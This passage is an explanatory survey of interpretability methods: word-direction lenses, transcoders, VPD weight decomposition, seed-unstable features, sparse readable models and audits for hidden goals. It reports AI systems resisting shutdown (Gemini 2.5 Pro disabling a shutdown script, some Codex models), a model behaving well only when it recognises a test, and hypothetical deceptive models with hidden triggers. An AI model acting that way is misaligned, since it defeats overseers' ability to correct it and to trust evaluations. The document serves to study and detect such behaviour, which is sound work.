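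Combinations of these word directions account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Even in concept vectors, recorded just before the model responded to requests such as "Tell me about" followed by a topic, a median of only 6–7% of the variation lay along word directions. Yet this part matters most for what the model reports. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the part along word directions for that of another item brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder.

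The lens measures what the model is disposed to say, so people may still have words for the other 90% of its activity. The team also looked at autoencoder features outside the reportable part and found mostly low-level grammar and bookkeeping, which linguists and programmers have long had names for. In one test, a passage led up to an adjective and the model produced one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens until the prompt asked for the part of speech.

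The character count that determines line breaks is an even clearer case, because researchers had already worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed line lengths, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line break. When the prompt asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 places in the passage. The same swap then changed the answer to "65". The results were similar across 11 passages.

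The model therefore uses the character count to break lines without holding it in a form it can report, and converts it to that form when a question requires it. A researcher who relied on the lens during the line-breaking task would have found nothing to name, although "number of characters so far" is a good name for the count. Researchers have also named entropy neurons, whose activity has little to do with any particular word.

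The lens has one direction per token, so it can also miss concepts that the model could report. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to put them together. A concept that takes a whole sentence to express might be spread over too many words to be recognisable.

At some places in a text, the researchers could not make sense of the highest-scoring words. They do not know whether these lists are noise from the averaging, concepts without a one-word name, or real content that they failed to recognise, and they have not measured how often such lists occur. Recalculating J from a different set of prompts would help to rule out noise, because a list produced by chance should change. If a list stayed the same, researchers could collect the passages that produce it and test whether people can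 learn to recognise new ones, as the grandmasters did with chess positions.

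## Is the gap in the method or in the model?

When nobody can name a circuit, the tools may have divided the model into the wrong parts, or that part of the model may have no mechanism that can be described briefly. Better tools would solve the first problem but not the second. Researchers disagree about which is more common, and most of the evidence comes from small models and simple tasks.

### What the tools leave out

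Ameisen and colleagues make much of the case against the tools by listing their own method's limitations. One is that its graphs leave out attention, as with the multiple-choice question about World War II. For the same reason, the graphs don't show how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" by repeating the word that followed "Aunt" earlier, a simple step that researchers had already explained in very small models. Kamath and colleagues later added attention to the graphs, but other gaps remain.

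The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph doesn't show them. The team found them by comparing Jordan with an unknown name, "Michael Batkin". Without a suitable comparison, a researcher would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

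Dictionaries can also divide a concept too finely, a problem known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder got larger. Suppose a model stores four animals and three sizes separately, as seven features. A large dictionary might instead learn twelve, one for each combination, such as "small dog" or "large horse". All twelve labels would be correct, but they wouldn't show that the model stores size separately from animal.

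A transcoder can reproduce a layer's activations by a different mechanism from the model's own. To check for this, the team made the same changes in the model and in the transcoder-based imitation behind each graph, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. So a researcher may be unable to explain a long path in a graph because the model does not use that path.

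### Why there may be nothing short to find

The opposing case questions an assumption behind much dictionary research, that features with clear individual meanings make up everything a model computes. Researchers have found many concepts stored as directions, but some of what a model has learned could be stored in no single place. A chess program, for example, may choose a move because it has examined thousands of possible continuations. The choice is predictable, yet no single activation has to contain the reason for it. Language models do not run such a search explicitly, but many small rules acting together could produce a similar result.

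In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott compare large models with the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking every molecule. Both have huge numbers of parts that affect one another weakly and non-linearly, and scientists usually describe such systems at a higher level. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a paragraph could capture the behaviour of a model whose weights can fill terabytes, because if it could, a much smaller model should be able to do the same job.

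The argument that a network may have no short description is more persuasive for a whole model than for a single circuit. An encyclopaedia is too long to summarise in a paragraph, but many of its entries have short summaries. Training also doesn't necessarily find the smallest network for a task. The modular-addition networks used thousands of weights to compute what a one-line formula can, and people could replace them with that formula.

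Their argument about exceptions is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity may exist to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, so a short description would omit the cases where mistakes are most likely. The list of addition rules that Nikankin and colleagues found is consistent with this argument, since it did not explain which sums the model would get wrong.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the circuit performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The researchers may have missed part of a simple mechanism, or the model may use different parts for different formats and have no single mechanism.

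### Four tests and their predictions

The two sides can explain most past failures, so a useful test has to give different results depending on who is right. It should also allow for a third possibility, that the mechanism is short but people lack the concept. Four tests could help:

| Test | If the tools are at fault | If there is no short mechanism | If people lack the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
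| Trace the computation in other units | Some units give a small circuit that people can name | The circuit stays large or irregular in all units | Several kinds of unit give a small circuit, still without a name |
| Train the dictionary again with a new random seed | Individual features change, but the quantity they jointly represent does not | No small set of features or directions accounts for the behaviour in any run | The same small structure returns, still without a name |
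| Compare with an untrained network | Better units reveal compact structure only in the trained network | Training changes behaviour without producing compact structure | Compact structure appears only after training, still without a name |
| Rebuild the behaviour from a description | A short description in familiar terms works | Only a long list of rules works | A short formula works, but people cannot say what its quantities mean |

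In each of these tests, a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because an eleventh kind of unit might give a small circuit even if the first ten all gave large ones.

### Tracing the computation in other units

For the Dallas question, neurons and transcoder features led to the same six groups, although in different models. This agreement suggests that neither the transcoder nor the choice of neurons created the main steps. Arora and colleagues also tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about state capitals. Changing its activity switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of them. But people could already describe the main steps, so these results do not show that using different units can make a circuit nameable when it wasn't before.

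Features and neurons both describe a network's activity, while a newer approach divides up the weights, which perform the computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to split the weights into components, only a few of which should matter on any given input, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explained in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that this method took too much computation and depended heavily on its settings, and they proposed a version that needs less computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced the latest version, VPD, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

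VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. A piece reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u:

output of a piece = u × (v · activations)

For example, a layer might receive two numbers, x and y, and output x + y and x − y. Its weights can be split by output, with one piece computing the sum and the other the difference, or by input, with one piece carrying x to both outputs and the other carrying y. In either split, the pieces add up to the same weights. But if the layer only receives pairs such as (3, 3) and (3, −3), one of the two results is always zero, so the split by output needs only one piece at a time, while the split by input always needs both. VPD therefore favors the split by output.

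VPD trains another network to rate how much each piece matters on a given input, from 0 to 1. Weakening or removing any combination of unimportant pieces should leave the model's predictions unchanged. Testing different combinations matters because two pieces can cancel out. If one adds five points to an answer and the other subtracts five, removing both has no effect, but removing only one does. A test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would not show that either one matters. During training, VPD tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones.

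The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into pieces, leaving out only the ones that convert tokens to activations and back. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The table compares the full model with versions that use different sets of pieces. The last column shows how much of its original training the full model had needed to reach the same loss.

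| Version | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A small increase in loss can hide a large drop in ability. In one experiment, a model reduced to the pieces that supposedly mattered performed no better than the original had after an eighth of its training.

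The search for damaging combinations also found weaknesses. The team used KL divergence, which is zero when predictions are identical, to measure how far the predictions moved from the original. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but a value of 40 means that removing some combinations of supposedly irrelevant pieces can ruin the predictions.

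With each method trained in its usual way, VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach a given loss. That comparison favours VPD because it learns to match the model's final output, while transcoders learn to match each layer. When all the methods were trained on the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, but it performed better when the test differed from the training objective.

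The pieces tend to matter on recognisable kinds of text, and some describe computations that would be hard to see in a single attention head. For example, two pieces work together to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". Pieces in attention layers typically span several heads, which supports the view that some attention behaviour is puzzling because researchers treat each head as a unit. The team also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

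Other pieces still have no single meaning. Some seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along or against the reading direction. The team added a training penalty to separate such computations but does not claim it is the best solution.

The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the method as more or less ready for larger models that people care about. That remains a prediction, since the largest model in the demonstrations has 67 million parameters. One reader objected that the method looks for pieces that matter on few tokens. If a model pursued a goal throughout a conversation, the relevant circuit might be active almost all the time, and the method would be biased against representing it as one piece.

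### Training the dictionary again

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random values. If its features were the model's true units, different starting values should lead to much the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found similar instability in three language models and several types of autoencoder, although its extent depended on the type.

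A label for one of the other 70% may describe a real pattern in the activations, but a researcher who used a different seed might never see that feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another autoencoder. Across several models and types of autoencoder, stable features contributed most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of them often covered a set of directions that reappeared in other runs, so the unstable features are not all noise.

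Suppose that a model stores a quantity as a point in a plane. One autoencoder learns two features at right angles and represents a point as 3 along the first and 4 along the second. Another learns two features turned 45 degrees from those and represents the same point as 4.95 and 0.71. Both describe the point exactly, but neither feature from one run matches a feature from the other. Any difference in the labels would come from the choice of axes. The plane is the same in both cases, so a researcher would do better to try to label the plane.

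Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this situation with artificial data whose true structure they knew. The autoencoders recovered the right set of directions but divided it differently in each run. This suggests testing a group of features with no label by retraining the dictionary and checking whether the group's directions and its effect on behaviour return, even if the individual features do not.

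If unstable features usually have weak effects, they are unlikely to explain most circuits that strongly change a model's output. This check does not apply directly to C16, the cluster involved in unsafe medical advice, because C16 consists of neurons, not learned features. Researchers would have to change the clustering instead. If C16 split into a medical group and an instruction-following group when they asked for 40 clusters instead of 20, the original choice of 20 would partly explain its uncertain label.

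### Comparing with an untrained network

This control revealed the high label scores for random language models. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a similar case from image research, a 2020 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. For at least one popular technique, the maps barely changed when the researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.

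Comparing trained and untrained networks cannot fully settle whether the gap is in the method or in the model. If a structure appears only after training, the network probably learned it. But people might still lack the concept needed to name it, or it might belong to a mechanism with no short description.

The comparison would be more useful for circuits than for single features. Researchers could train a model, trace a circuit for a task, and use the same procedure on a copy with random weights. It would be fairer to compare how well a short description predicts the effects of new interventions in each network than to compare only the sizes of the circuits. A network that cannot do the task may have a small circuit because there is little effect to explain.

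### Models trained to have readable circuits

Rebuilding a behaviour from its description is the hardest of the four tests, because anything the description leaves out should cause errors. The hand-made curve detector passed an early version of this test. A description is also useful if it predicts failures that nobody has seen yet. Some of the best examples of this come from models that researchers designed to be easy to read.

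In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then found the smallest circuit that could do the task to a fixed standard. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well.

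One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching mark. This task uses nine of the 41 connections between the four main components and the rest of the network.

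Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The model marks each opening bracket and averages these marks over all the tokens so far. If the average exceeds a threshold, the model treats the list as nested and writes two closing brackets. This is an odd way to count, because the average also depends on the length of the text. The following figures are invented, with a threshold of 0.15:

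| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
| Simple list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 11 | 0.18 | Two brackets, wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from their description and found them in the full model, not only in the isolated circuit. This is much better evidence than finding a label that fits old examples. But the description is incomplete. It leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons in the circuit, along with 1,217 connections between them and the rest of the network.

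Readable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The team chose the three circuits it explained by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

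These results do not show that an ordinary model contains the same circuits. Training under a restriction can change which solution a network learns. For example, networks with limited attention learned to add with the pizza algorithm instead of the clock. A dense model might close brackets using hundreds of overlapping rules that have no equivalent in the sparse one. The readable circuit would then show that the task has a short solution, but not how the dense model solves it.

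Gao and colleagues report that similarly capable dense models also made mistakes on long nested lists, as expected from the averaging mechanism. This makes it more likely that the dense models use some kind of average too, but different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs.

The other evidence comes from what the team calls bridges, which are learned maps that translate activations at each step between an existing dense model and a sparse model trained alongside it. In the sparse model, the team changed the activity that records the type of quotation mark from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model, the probability of a single mark rose steeply. A similar change from "return True" to "while True" made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

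So the dense models store information that corresponds to these parts of the sparse ones, but this doesn't show that the same steps connect the parts. To test this, researchers could change each node of the sparse circuit, translate the change into the dense model, and check whether every later step there responds as the circuit predicts. If only the final answer responded as predicted, the readable circuit would be a useful substitute for the dense model but a poor explanation of it.

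The inefficiency of sparse models is also relevant to the other side of the dispute. Dense networks may be efficient because they reuse the same parts for many purposes, which would make their circuits hard to separate. Gao and colleagues themselves accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### When several descriptions fit

Even a description that reproduces a behaviour may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that several circuits in a network can account for the same behaviour, and several algorithms can account for the same circuit.

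Consider an invented network that receives two digits, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and has to decide whether they differ. It has four neurons. P is 1 if only a is 1, and Q is 1 if only b is 1. R is the sum of the digits, and S is 1 if both are 1. The network answers "different" if its score is above 0.25:

score = 0.5P + 0.5Q + 0.5R − S

| a, b | Contribution of P and Q | Contribution of R and S | Full score |
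|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q give the right answer on their own, and so do R and S. One circuit checks for each of the two ways in which the digits can differ, and the other counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two. A researcher who looks for a single circuit that reproduces all the answers could report either, but the full explanation includes both. If she removed the circuit she had found and saw that the network still worked, she would know to look for another.

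The meaning of P is also uncertain. It could be "a is 1 and b is 0" or "a is greater than b", which are equivalent when the inputs can only be 0 or 1. If the network can also receive larger numbers, the researcher can try a = 3 and b = 2 to distinguish them. If it will only receive 0 and 1, both descriptions predict the same behaviour and she can use the more convenient one.

Joshi and colleagues generalise this reply. Existing experiments often leave several possible explanations that fit the evidence equally well, and new kinds of experiment can rule some of them out. They compare this to two pieces of iron, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently when someone brings a magnet near them.

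The data can also limit what researchers are able to distinguish. Joshi and colleagues discuss an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts in which some concepts have changed. Under certain assumptions, it is mathematically guaranteed to recover the concepts that vary. But if sentiment always changes together with topic, it cannot separate the two. A circuit found with such data might seem to have no clear name only because the researchers never varied one concept without the other. The three possible labels for C16 are a similar case, since the researchers removed it on only one medical prompt.

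### When the mapping does the work

To say that a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a mapping between its activations and the algorithm's quantities. The mapping in the Dallas experiment was simple, since activity in one group of features meant Texas and activity in another meant California. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that researchers can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

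Suppose another network only stores the two digits as a single number, a + 2b. The pairs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) become 0, 1, 2 and 3. A researcher claims that this number represents whether the digits differ, and supplies a table that translates 0 and 3 as "same" and 1 and 2 as "different". Her table is always right, but the comparison happens in the table, since the network has only stored its input.

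Interventions may not expose this mistake. The researcher's algorithm predicts that changing "same" to "different" will change the answer. If nothing restricts her mapping, she can look for an activation that makes the later layers give the new answer and declare that it stands for "different". For this to work, different inputs must produce different activations in the layer, since no mapping can separate two inputs whose activations are the same. The later layers must also be capable of producing every answer the algorithm requires. Many networks may meet these conditions, including some that do not use the proposed algorithm.

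One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as a single direction with a cut-off. The researcher's claim would then fail, because no cut-off puts 1 and 2 on one side and both 0 and 3 on the other. But this restriction assumes that models store quantities in a simple form. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count follows a curve through six dimensions, so a single direction would miss much of how the model stores it. Researchers therefore need to justify the limit they choose, preferably by showing how later parts of the model use the activations.

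Researchers can count the mapping as part of the explanation. A table with an entry for every input is as long as the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and it does poorly as a compact proof because checking every entry takes so much computation. Researchers should also fit the mapping on some inputs, test it on others, and repeat the procedure on an untrained network.

Without these restrictions, a mapping could attach a familiar name to any unlabelled circuit. Someone could build one table that translates C16's activity into "medication reminders" and another that translates it into "following instructions", and both could fit every prompt in the original experiment.

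## What can be done with a circuit nobody can name?

Researchers can switch off C16 without knowing what it represents. When Arora and colleagues switched it off, the unsafe medical advice stopped on the prompt they tested. A developer who only wanted to stop that advice could use this result, but couldn't learn from it how the model behaves on other prompts, because that depends on what C16 does there.

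The table sorts the uses of interpretability by whether they need a name, and lists what can sometimes do the same job:

| Use | Does it need a name? | What can do the job instead |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a model | No | The measured effect of the intervention |
| Detecting a known behaviour | No | Examples with and without the behaviour |
| Comparing two models | No | The same prompts, run through both |
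| Deciding that a mechanism is unwanted | Usually | Data that separate wanted from unwanted behaviour |
| Explaining a decision to a person | Yes | Sometimes an explanation from outside the circuit |
| Ruling out a hidden goal | Usually | A limit on what the unnamed part can do |

### Steering, detecting and comparing

Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a case from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate of such behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. A team led by Jack Lindsey derived a direction for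 this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple direction.

The researchers could subtract the direction without knowing what it represented, but they needed to know that to interpret the result. The 8% is evidence of how the model behaves outside tests only if the direction represents recognising a test. If it also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour. The Google DeepMind team does not think this happened, but lists it as something to check. Intervening on several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, so the result depended on which direction the researchers chose.

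To detect a known behaviour, researchers collect examples with and without it and train a probe on the model's activations to tell them apart. They could also train a probe on the activity of an unlabelled circuit. So far, names have not helped much with detection. The Google DeepMind team expected probes built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that attempts to detect lies with such features generally did no better than simpler methods.

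However, a detector without a name is harder to correct. Suppose a model gives 10,000 replies, 100 of them unsafe, and an unlabelled circuit is active before 90 of the unsafe replies and 1% of the safe ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones. If the operator knew that the circuit responded to medication, she could guess where the false alarms came from. Without a label, she has to read through the false alarms and look for a pattern.

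Researchers can also start comparing two models without naming anything inside them. In a project supervised by Google DeepMind researchers, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin measured where a reasoning model's predictions differed from those of a base model. They found few large differences, mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could do this too, but was bad at judging when. The team then had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back over it. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

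A developer could also check whether C16 contributes more to the same 150 prompts in a new version of a model than in the old version. A large change would be a reason to investigate, but it would not show whether the new version was better or worse.

### Deciding what to remove

Anyone who wants to remove an unwanted mechanism first has to recognise it as unwanted. Marks and colleagues built a method called SHIFT around this step. They tested it on a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could get every answer right from gender alone. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

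The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, and its circuit had 67 features. The researchers inspected each one by hand. They judged 55 irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession, worst group |
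|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Without them, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the gender column. The original classifier mostly predicted gender, and removing the 55 features almost eliminated this behavior. After retraining, it predicted professions about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although its own training data still included no male nurses or female professors.

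Nobody could have made this choice from the size of each feature's effect. Suppose one feature responds to hospital vocabulary and another to the word "she". In the training biographies, both are active for nurses and inactive for professors, so removing either one lowers the training score in the same way. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what they respond to or test them on biographies of male nurses.

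The fourth row shows the result of using such data. The researchers ignored the feature labels and removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. Accuracy on profession was the same as with human judgement, though accuracy on the worst group was lower. Training directly on the balanced data worked better still, so names are most useful when nobody has data that separate the two signals.

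Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons. They found essentially none of them interpretable, so they could not judge which to remove and gave up. The lack of names was only part of the problem, because removing neurons chosen with the help of balanced data also worked poorly.

SHIFT does not require people to know the unwanted signal in advance, but here the researchers had built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for. They might have missed a signal they had never considered. They would also have had to guess whether to remove a feature with no label, since keeping it could preserve the bias and removing it could make the classifier less accurate.

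### Explaining a decision

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the bank tells the applicant that cluster 16 lowered her score by four points. An engineer could check this by removing the cluster. But the applicant still cannot tell whether the decision depended on her income or her postcode, so she has no basis for contesting it.

A useful explanation can come from outside the circuit. Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They did not need to examine its activations. The explanation may not apply to other models, though. The research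 group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

### When 60% of a circuit looks harmless

An auditor can find a hidden goal with one well-tested label, but to rule out a hidden goal she also has to account for the unlabeled parts of the circuit. Suppose she traces the circuit that determines whether a coding assistant reports a fault in its own work. If her labels cover 60% of the circuit's influence on the answer and none is alarming, she still has to account for the other 40%.

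An auditor has seen the features that were easiest to label, so finding no problems in them is weaker evidence about the rest than a random sample would provide. A customs inspector who opens 60% of the crates in a shipment and finds nothing can be more confident about the others if she picked the crates at random.

Say the circuit has 100 equally influential features, and 60 of them have labels. Before the audit, she thought there was a 10% chance that five of the features served a hidden goal and a 90% chance that none did. She would recognise any of the five if she managed to label it. The value of her clean result then depends on how likely she was to do so:

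| Chance of labelling each harmful feature (invented) | Chance that all five stay unlabelled | Chance of a hidden goal after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as for the other features | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 17% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 6.2% |
| 0% | 100% | 10% |

The labels cover 60% of the influence in every row, yet the result can give strong reassurance or none. The lower rows are quite plausible because labellers usually work from ordinary text, where a hidden goal may rarely come up. The goal may also depend on several features whose individual labels look harmless.

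The 60% is also an average over the prompts in the audit. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If none of the audit's prompts suggests that date, the features that detect it have no influence, and the auditor could label the entire circuit without seeing them.

Her conclusion would be justified if she were as likely to label a harmful feature as a harmless one, and if her prompts covered the situations she cares about. She could test the first assumption on models with known hidden goals. In one such experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others to find it without telling them what it was. The Google DeepMind team considers this work valuable but points out that the searchers had a dataset containing some of the documents used to instil the goal. Some of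 their solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a goal that arose by accident.

Alternatively, the auditor could look for a limit on how much the unlabelled features can affect the output, without knowing what they mean. Suppose the labelled features give "report the fault" a lead of six points, and the unlabelled ones add another four. If the labelled lead never falls below six, the unlabelled features never subtract more than four, and nothing outside the circuit interferes, the model will always report the fault. But the audit only measured the four points on its own prompts. On another prompt, the unlabelled features might subtract 12 points, and the model would hide the fault. The limit has to hold for every relevant input, and labelling the other features cannot establish that.

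She could also remove the unlabelled features. If the model still worked well enough, she would no longer have to vouch for them, though she would have to check that other parts had not taken over their role.

Developers who publish audits should therefore report more than that they found no alarming features. Readers also need to know how much of the influence had labels, which prompts the auditors used, and how often the same procedure finds a planted goal.

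### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, is looking for assurance about neural networks that does not depend on describing them in words. Its researchers want to write a formal explanation of a network's structure that a computer program could use to calculate how often the network behaves in a given way. According to *ARC progress update* (2025), such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. ARC has called these "heuristic explanations", but now prefers the term "mechanistic estimate", which emphasises the resulting number.

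Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each of which is true for one input in a million. All three hold for one input in 10¹⁸, so nobody would find a case by trying random inputs. A program given the three conditions could estimate each probability from roughly a million inputs and multiply the results.

The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues must allow for the worst case in whatever nobody has explained, while a heuristic estimate treats the unexplained parts as independent unless the explanation includes a connection between them. This gives a more useful number, but the number will be wrong if the explanation leaves out an important connection.

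The program also shouldn't generalise from examples without a reason. For example, a network might have 1,000 possible inputs and an explanation that gives no reason to expect "yes" more often than "no". The program tries 100 inputs and gets "yes" every time. Ordinary sampling would suggest that the network always answers "yes". ARC's program should count those 100 answers and assume that half of the other 900 are "yes", which gives an estimate of 55%. If the network does always answer "yes", ARC believes there must be a short explanation for this, and the program should estimate 100% only once it has that explanation.

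The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still far from doing this for a language model. *AlgZoo* describes a collection of tiny trained networks that ARC released in January 2026. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest that the researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32. In their simplest worked example, a network with ten parameters finds the smaller of two numbers. The researchers used its weights to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating it as precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of test runs.

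A network with 432 parameters finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Researchers could describe five of its 16 neurons. One roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. Using the same idea, the researchers built a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's neurons had no counterpart in the hand-built one, and small errors in the neuron descriptions added up, so the researchers could not calculate how accurate the trained network was.

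The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had more success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents a program that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. The program passes an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer because nobody had optimised it for the hardware. It also gave usable estimates for some events 100 times too rare for sampling to measure. However, random networks have no learned mechanisms to explain, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder.

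Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents ARC's work as a backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano bases the plan on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation takes not much more effort than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

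*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises an objection that resembles the auditor's problem. A program that looks for explanations of a model's performance in training doesn't need to explain a hidden goal that has no effect on that performance. It would have to be designed to cover such a goal reliably without also having to explain every other irrelevant detail. In a 2026 comment, someone who had returned to ARC claimed that the organisation now had much clearer answers to most of these questions.

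### How much understanding is enough?

The Google DeepMind team has given up its earlier aim of reverse-engineering whole networks. Its researchers now choose a task that bears on safety, try the simplest methods first, and aim to find out within about two weeks whether a new direction is promising. They believe networks have clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Interpretability's successes have come from the clear structure. The team accepts strategies that ignore the messy rules or limit their effects, even if this means "inherently incomplete understanding". On this view, an unlabelled circuit deserves more work if that work improves results on some task.

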